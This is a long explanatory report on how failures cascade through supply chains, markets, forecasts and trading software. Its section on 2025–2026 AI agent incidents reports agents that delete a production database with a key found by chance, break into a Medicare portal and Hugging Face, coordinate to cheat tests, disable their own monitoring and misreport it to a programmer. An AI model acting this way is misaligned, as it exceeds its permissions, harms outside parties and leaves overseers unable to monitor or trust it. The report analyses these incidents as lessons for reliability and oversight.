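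In May 2020 Pichler and colleagues forecast that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. The median of other forecasts was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%. Pichler and colleagues' forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Their forecasts for individual industries were wrong by about 14 percentage points on average. Even a version revised with hindsight put car production in the second quarter at 63% of its normal level, when it was actually just above 20%.

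The fixed recipe did much worse. Combined with the two most severe versions of the lockdown, it made the model economy shrink by about half. The result therefore depended heavily on firms' ability to improvise or go without missing inputs.

In one experiment, the researchers removed 80% of the workers from one industry at a time and left the rest of the economy alone. When they did this to the repair and installation of machinery, which is less than 0.5% of the economy, total output fell by about 50% within a month. The same shock to recreational and personal services, an industry six times as large, cut output by only 6%. An industry's size was a poor guide to its importance, because almost everyone eventually needs repairs and nobody in the model could get them another way.

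This is the most alarming number in the study and one of the least realistic, because real firms would postpone maintenance, train their own staff or pay repairers to work overtime. Losing 80% of an industry's workers is also very different from one repair company's software failing. A software fault would be comparable only if it reached most repair companies at once, for instance through a scheduling system they all used.

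*Global supply-chain effects of COVID-19 control measures* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated lockdowns week by week, using data on trade between industries worldwide. In its strictest scenarios, transport capacity fell by 80%, and the supply of labour fell much less for essential work, such as electricity supply, than for other work. A simulated two-month lockdown in China alone reduced the world's annual output by 3.5%. Adding Europe and the US raised the loss to 12.6%, and a worldwide lockdown raised it to 26.8%.

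In the scenario with a lockdown only in China, the country lost 16.7% of its annual output directly and another 4.8% through disrupted supply chains. Without lockdowns of their own, the US lost 0.6%, Vietnam lost 5.2%, and Jamaica, which depends on tourism, lost 11.4%. Stocks of goods delayed many of these losses by weeks or months. In most of the examples, direct damage was larger than the losses through supply chains. In one scenario with lockdowns in China, Europe and the US, German car production fell by 28.8%, of which only 4 percentage points came from suppliers.

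Guan and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to predict the true cost of the pandemic, and their model produced much larger losses than those that occurred. World output fell by about 3% in 2020. In the model, a two-month worldwide lockdown with 80% restrictions cost only 7.2% more than one with 20% restrictions, so even the milder lockdown was far more damaging than the real year. Some of the difference arose because lockdowns varied between countries and governments spent heavily to support incomes. But the model also used fixed recipes, although it let firms look for suppliers in other regions. Pichler and colleagues' results suggest that such recipes greatly exaggerate how far a shortage spreads.

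### Oil below zero

Oil wells kept producing when travel stopped almost at once in the spring of 2020. By mid-April, US refineries were processing 24% less crude oil than a year earlier, and the surplus went into storage. On April 20, the price of one widely traded oil contract fell to minus $40.32 a barrel, which meant sellers were paying buyers to take the oil.

The contract was a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date, for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US grade of crude oil. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, and a buyer who still holds one when it expires must collect the oil in Cushing, Oklahoma. Only about 1% of contracts end in delivery. Most holders are investors or firms protecting themselves against price changes, and they sell before the contract expires. The May contract expired on April 21.

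In *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) calculated that Cushing's tanks were 76% full. They had room for about 18 million more barrels, but other companies had probably leased some of that space already. An investor without storage therefore had to find a buyer with storage within about a day.

Many investors were in that position. The *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, shows that trading opened that day with 108,593 May contracts outstanding, or about 109 million barrels, far more than usual so close to expiry. Buyers with no commercial use for the oil held just over half of them. The price started at $17.73, drifted down through the morning and crossed zero at 2:08 p.m. It then fell almost another $40 in 20 minutes.

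Relatively few trades caused this. Of the roughly 59,000 ordinary May contracts traded that day, only about 8,000 traded after 2 p.m. Yet the official closing price depended on trading between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m., and traders had agreed to exchange another 52,000 contracts at or very near that price, whatever it turned out to be. The exchange's circuit breakers paused trading several times, but a pause helps only if it brings in new buyers, and few people had spare storage for oil.

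The closing price of minus $37.63 also affected people who had not traded the contract, because many sales of physical oil use the WTI price as a reference. Two indices that oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia use to price their sales to the US also went negative. But the damage did not last, and oil kept flowing. The June contract closed that day at about $20 a barrel. The May contract was back above zero within six hours and expired the next day at $10.01.

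This is probably the clearest case in the pandemic of a small amount of trading having a huge effect on a market. It required an unusual combination of full tanks, an expiring contract and many holders who could not take delivery. It is still unclear how much each contributed. The CFTC's staff did not identify a root cause or assess whether any trader had behaved improperly. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called their work "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason.

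### The dash for cash

A month earlier, the much larger market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, had nearly stopped functioning. Investors normally buy Treasuries when they are frightened, and they did so in early March 2020. But from March 9 to March 18, Treasury prices fell along with share prices. The interest rate on ten-year Treasuries rose by 0.64 percentage points, which corresponds to a price fall of about 6%.

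Investors sold Treasuries because they needed cash and Treasuries were the easiest thing to sell, not because they had lost faith in the US government. Mutual funds had to pay customers who were withdrawing money, and foreign central banks wanted dollars. Firms with losses on futures and similar contracts faced margin calls, which are demands for more cash as security. Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion of Treasuries in March, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, as quoted in Institutional Investor's *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren't to Blame*.

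On a normal day, buying and selling in the Treasury market roughly balance, but in March 2020 nearly everyone wanted to sell. Foreign selling over the month came to about half of one normal day's turnover, which Brookings' *How did COVID-19 disrupt the market for U.S. Treasury debt* puts at an average of nearly $600 billion in 2019. Even so, somebody had to hold the bonds until buyers returned. Dealers, mostly large banks, normally do this by buying from sellers and keeping the bonds for a while. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) found that dealers' capacity to do so was small compared with the volume of trading in times of stress. The fast trading firms that provide much of the market's activity in calm times did not appear to fill the gap. Older bonds are especially awkward for dealers to take on because they trade less often and are harder to value.

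Hedge funds added to the selling through the basis trade. A fund might buy a US government bond for $99.90 and at the same time sell a futures contract that lets it deliver the bond later for $100. The profit of 10 cents is almost certain but tiny, so the fund borrows heavily, putting up perhaps $2 of its own money for each bond. If a rush of selling pushes the bond down to $99 while the futures price stays at $100, the fund has lost 90 cents on paper, nearly half of its capital. It would recover the loss by holding the bond until delivery, but its lenders may not let it wait. If it has to sell, it pushes the bond's price down further. The same loop of leverage and forced sales occurred in 2008, but this time it affected government bonds that are widely considered the safest asset in the world.

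Sources disagree about how much the hedge funds mattered. The FSB thought leveraged investors had probably contributed to the worst days, while a Harvard researcher cleared them of blame, according to a headline in Institutional Investor. Foreign holders and mutual funds were also selling on a large scale, so the market would probably have been under severe strain even without hedge funds.

The Fed announced on Sunday, March 15 that it would buy large amounts of Treasuries and mortgage securities, but interest rates kept rising for three more days. They began to fall on March 19, when the Fed sharply increased its actual purchases. *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020*, by the economist Annette Vissing-Jørgensen, uses this timing to argue that the purchases worked and the announcement mostly did not. That makes sense if the sellers were short of cash, since an announcement would not give them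 the money to meet margin calls. Between the start of the year and the end of March, the Fed bought over $1 trillion of Treasuries, more than in any of its three bond-buying programmes after 2008. The European Central Bank announced a €750 billion programme on March 18, and the Bank of England announced purchases of £200 billion the next day.

Some of the financial system's defences worked without help. Banks had more capital than in 2008 because of the reforms after that crisis, and the FSB found that clearing houses remained resilient, although some of their margin calls may have been larger than expected. These calls protected the clearing houses but drained cash from the firms that had to meet them when cash was already scarce.

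The economist Jon Danielsson (2026) uses that month to argue, in lecture slides titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. A cyberattack that stops a bank's payments would be an expensive nuisance on a calm day, but on March 16, 2020, other banks might have taken the missing payments as a sign that the bank was insolvent. The example is hypothetical, but it fits how lenders behaved in 2008 and applies equally to an accidental fault.

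### Forecasts that stopped working

Electricity companies have to forecast demand closely because they can store little of what they generate. France's main supplier, EDF, uses statistical models that learn from several years of data how demand varies with the weather, the season and the day of the week. When the country locked down in March 2020, factories and offices closed, and electricity demand on every weekday began to resemble demand on a Saturday.

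Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), three EDF researchers, tested a model of this kind in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They trained it on data up to August 2019. Its average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the lockdown's first month. In megawatts, the typical error grew from about 1,100 to nearly 3,000, the output of about three of France's smaller nuclear reactors. The model used the previous day's demand as one of its inputs, but it kept forecasting too much demand because it had learned how Monday's demand normally relates to Sunday's, and such relationships had changed.

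EDF's experts corrected the forecasts by hand while the researchers looked for better methods.

| Method | Error before lockdown | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model that keeps adjusting to new data | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, told when the lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
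| Weighted mix of many methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Automatic adjustment removed only part of the error. Having a person tell the model that something had changed on March 16 removed much more. Italian data helped for a similar reason, because Italy had locked down a week earlier. A model that applied the change in Italian demand to France was the best single method there for the first two days. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by May the Italian correction was making the forecasts worse overall.

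The most accurate mix of models included a crude one that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, this model was less accurate than the standard one, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so adding it to the mix cut the error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Models that err in different directions are safer than several copies of the best one, at least when conditions change suddenly.

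The researchers tested on past data and used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so the errors in daily use would have been somewhat larger. Another paper, *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), reports a similar improvement from adding data on people's movements, which cut errors during lockdowns by about 25 to 40%.

The bad forecasts did not cause a blackout in France. Demand was unusually low, and overestimating demand is generally safer than underestimating it because operators can turn power stations down. Obst and colleagues still described errors this large as a threat to the proper functioning of the network. Danielsson calls the underlying problem "wrong-way risk". People trust a model because it performs well in normal times, but it performs worst in the rare conditions when they need it most.

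A forecasting model can also give too much weight to data from a crisis. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested year-ahead forecasts for France and Germany. Forecasts made during the spring lockdown carried the low demand forward and stayed far too low for much of the following year, much as the wholesaler in the bullwhip example treats one week's orders as permanent. With the lockdown dates as an input, the model treated the drop as temporary and its forecasts returned to roughly the earlier level. Nobody had those dates in April 2020, although planners knew that the lockdown would end.

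## What AI agents have done with live access, 2025–2026

EDF's models only produced forecasts, and people decided what to do with them. By 2026, many companies had let AI agents change live systems themselves. The best-documented incidents that followed involved software companies and a statistics website, not power grids or food suppliers, but they are still the best evidence of how an agent can do damage when nobody has attacked or misused it.

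### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, roughly the online equivalent of a hard disk.

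The agent needed an access key to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control of the company's account with Railway, which hosted its data. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, and the backups stored on it appear to have been deleted too.

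Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

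PocketOS got its data back about two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. PocketOS therefore had better backups than it knew, but these did not help the rental firms on Saturday. The firms kept working manually because enough information survived in other systems.

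Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added a delay for those too.

Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. One rule the agent quoted banned destructive commands in Git, the software that tracks changes to code. Read literally, this rule did not cover deleting a storage volume.

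### A search for health statistics

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent could use the internet but had no account on any of the government systems it later tried to enter. It also lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

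OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read personal information or deleted anything. But the agent created a small test file on the server, so it was able to change a live government system without permission.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
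| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old records, and took another four weeks to report it. It emailed the report to an address for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Australia's prime minister later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The twelve-week delay is probably more worrying than the damage, because if an agent had altered figures that other systems relied on, the error would have had ample time to spread.

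### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. Several discovered they could leave messages for each other through a system they shared.

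*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they assumed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained their answers and reject those obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set one up. On July 11, this led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share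 AI models, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. The investigators could not establish why so many runs had stopped at once. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, and it gave the team more than a thousand full records of what agents had done. However, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and the investigation did not cover the company's planned fixes.

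### Agents that switched off their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents working on the company's code had weakened the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In one case, on October 3, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off the alerts.

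OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring to make the result match the example it was following. It then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

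Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, so they did not overlook it. OpenAI suggested that they might have pursued their tasks too persistently, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The company is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A security team that receives no alerts because monitoring has been disabled will normally assume that nothing is wrong.

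### How common such incidents are

Other developers have reported similar cases. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' live systems. One of the three cases went undetected for months. In the same summer, a model from Meta broke into an outside company during a cybersecurity test, and one from the Chinese company Moonshot left its test environment to look up answers.

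None of the published incidents caused a wide loss of food, power or payments. Operators took several Australian government websites offline in October 2026 to fix flaws that researchers had found using AI. Most of the break-ins happened during tests, in which developers often ask a model to hack something, and a supermarket would not give its ordering agent such a task. The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because that agent had an ordinary research job.

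The published cases are not a random sample. Some companies will have missed their incidents, and others will have kept quiet about them. Dramatic failures, however, attract a lot of attention, while people rarely write about agents that do their job. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days.

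The number of agents that run without causing harm is also unknown, so these cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs. Even a thousand such breaches would be fewer than one per million runs. But most of those runs were probably very different from an agent working at a power company, and a very low failure rate can still produce frequent accidents if enough agents are running.

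### Why the agents went too far

An obvious cause of the deletion at PocketOS was that the key allowed too much, since a key that could only change web addresses could not have deleted the database. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offered narrower keys, but that customers could not easily tell which to choose. Crane complained that none of the keys limited the kinds of action a program could take. If both are right, a narrower key for the live system might still have allowed the deletion.

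Tight permissions would not have prevented the other break-ins. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could set up their message board using only the permissions they needed to install software, and the Medicare agent had no permission to enter the portal. An agent may be able to do much more than its list of permissions suggests, especially if it is good at finding security flaws.

Ambiguous instructions best explain the October cases. The agent stretched an instruction not to send chat messages to cover security alerts as well. Clearer wording would have helped, but hardly anyone giving such an instruction would think to add that the alerts should stay on. People leave much unsaid at work because their colleagues take it for granted.

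The Medicare agent had a clear enough task but pursued it beyond reasonable limits. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes a smaller case of the same problem. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

Each of these agents had met an obstacle, whether a login problem, data it could not get, a booking rule or an impossible task. A sensible employee would have stopped to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that persistence makes long-running agents useful but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After failures with one such model, it paused access, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Developers cannot simply train away this persistence, because an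 agent that gives up at the first obstacle would be of little use.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents also influenced one another. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent out roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Others recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

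Agents that run on the same model would probably have made some of the same mistakes even without any contact. These agents also passed mistakes to one another, including the false assumption about the scoring. The messages were somewhat less persuasive than the growth from 50 agents to 1,200 suggests, because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. Agents that trade or order stock could influence one another through prices and shortages, without a message board.

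### Why human approval may not be enough

ASD recommends keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves what an agent does. Such a person might well have saved PocketOS's database, if they had realised the volume was live. The safeguard weakens when agents act quickly or in large numbers, and when reviewers start approving actions out of habit.

A person who only monitors an agent cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Requiring approval beforehand solves this for a database, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm, but it does not work for a grid battery that must respond within seconds. An order to stop may also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed an instruction not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran more commands.

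Agents can also produce more activity than anyone can check. At ten seconds each, a person would need 24 eight-hour days to read the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident, which the agents produced in about five days. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account, as the programmer did in October, may therefore approve something that did not happen as described.

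People also start to approve requests out of habit. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but doing so repeatedly also forms the habit. If 99 requests out of 100 are harmless, a busy person soon learns to approve them without reading, and may approve the dangerous one too because it looks much like the rest.

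People can also lose skill when they leave work to a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The, doctors were also using a tool that gives advice, so engineers who supervise agents may lose skill faster or more slowly than they did.

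Loss of skill would matter most in an emergency. Some software engineers want agents to handle faults in live systems first and call a person only when the agents can't fix the problem. This would spare people many night-time calls and fix routine faults faster. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases and little practice in handling them.

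Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will one day try to repair a complex fault, fail, and make it harder to understand before anyone steps in. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and the effects of the attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein does not point to an outage that has unfolded this way. At PocketOS, though, an attempted repair turned a minor login problem into the loss of a live database.

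## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Software had operational access to financial markets long before AI agents existed. The trading programs of the early 2010s followed fixed rules and could not improvise around obstacles, so they only partly show what agents might do. But exchanges keep a timed record of every trade, so failures there are unusually easy to reconstruct. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a faulty software update.

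### The flash crash

Share prices had been sliding all day on May 6, 2010, as investors worried about Greek government debt. That afternoon a mutual fund company began selling futures to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Based on wide press reports, CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The order was for 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

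The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the crash with the CFTC. Their staff released the official findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The times below are in New York time and come from those findings, the futures exchange, and *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

| Time | Event |
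|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | E-mini prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has lost nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and futures prices stabilise |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach their low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares, at $39.98 two minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
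| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of the same size, which combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

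Tying the sale to trading volume created a possible feedback loop. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them within seconds, and every resale counted as volume. Suppose each contract changes hands five times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Selling 100 contracts then adds 500 to the market's volume, which leads the program to sell 45 more in the next minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, the program sells 90 more. The ratios of new sales to earlier sales, 0.45 and 0.9, work like R in the cascade model. The loop could speed up the sale but not make it larger, because the program stopped at 75,000 contracts.

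The fast firms could not absorb a sale this large. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts, which accounted for about a third of trading on the earlier days, and a much larger group of slower market makers. Both groups buy and sell all day but try to hold few contracts at any moment, and together they never held more than 6,000, or 8% of the fund's order. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors who were selling for longer than a few minutes sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought.

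As prices fell faster, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, according to the regulators' staff, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of that morning's number.

The high-frequency programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was about the same during the fall as on the previous days, but changed for the slower market makers. On ordinary days, too, the fast traders tended to fill the last buy orders at a given price just before the price dropped. This did little visible harm when other buyers were waiting at the next price down.

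### Why the futures recovered before the shares

The pause came from a circuit breaker called stop logic. Many traders leave orders that sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can set off the next. If these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly 0.5%, in either direction, the exchange stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

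The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It kept running afterward and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

Shares took longer to recover. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying cheap futures while selling shares or index funds. This absorbed much of the fund's sale but moved the selling pressure to the stock market. Many automated trading systems there stopped trading when prices moved unusually far, often because firms had programmed them to.

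The New York Stock Exchange also restricted trading in some falling shares, but trading in them continued on other exchanges. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders went to those other exchanges, which possibly had fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares reached their low 83 seconds after the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in them. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so sellers could not avoid its pause by trading it on another.

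The most extreme prices came from placeholder quotes. Exchange rules required some firms to quote prices at all times, and firms that did not want to trade met the requirement by quoting absurd ones. Accenture's one-cent trades and a trade in Apple at almost $100,000 a share were both matched with such quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

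### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected that the fund's sale was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the fund was selling. The objection is weak because volume counts every resale. The order was over twelve times what the fast traders and market makers together were willing to hold. Kyle and Obizhaeva similarly argue in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that sales that look small relative to a market's total trading can still be extreme for that market, and large enough to cause a crash.

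Eric Hunsader, who ran the data firm Nanex, instead blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 contracts from the fund and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up ten price levels of buy orders. He called the fund's program a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between futures and shares broke down, which left the fund dependent on buyers in a single market.

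In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash through spoofing. A spoofer places large orders he plans to cancel, so that other traders think many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

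Sarao's guilty plea does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. Sarao also manipulated the market on other days without a comparable collapse. The researchers could not rule out that some trading programs left the market in response to his orders, because the owners have not published how those programs worked.

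The regulators' explanation still seems the best: a large sale, made regardless of price, hit a market that was already short of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues found it consistent with their more detailed data, but they were less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. Published prices for a large index fund had been arriving later and later, and the recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed started to label the prices as late. Aldrich and colleagues tentatively suggested that traders may have left because they could not trust their data and returned when they could tell which prices were old.

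### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how SMARS failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

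In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the code to the eight servers that ran SMARS missed one, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

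Knight could have found the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a huge position building up after the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Knight's monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

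Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg then started running on those as well. Hochstein predicts that agents will worsen faults by trying to repair them, as Knight's engineers did.

Supervision failed at Knight mainly because staff did not understand what they saw. Forty-five minutes was long enough to disconnect SMARS, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. In the flash crash, the steepest fall lasted less than four minutes, and each firm could see only its own part of it.

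Catching the two failures would also have required different tests. A second technician could have prevented Knight's loss by comparing the eight servers. But no firm could have found the cause of the flash crash by testing its own program, because the damage came from the way many programs reacted to one another.

### Why neither became a lasting crisis

The flash crash cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion for a few minutes. No bad news about the companies had caused the fall, so investors with cash could expect to profit by buying once they trusted the prices. The rapid recovery also left lenders little time to demand cash and force leveraged firms to sell, as they had in 2008.

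The damage was also limited because the crash ended about an hour before the stock market closed. The worst prices therefore did not become closing prices, which funds and lenders use to value their holdings. The 2020 oil futures crash did more damage to other contracts partly because it happened as the exchange was setting the official price.

Cancelling trades protected people who had sold shares for a cent, but it can also discourage buyers in the next crash. A firm that buys a share very cheaply and sells it elsewhere at a normal price faces a loss if an exchange cancels only the purchase.

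Cancellations helped Knight much less, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight's losses took it to "the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within days, a group of investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. Knight merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013.

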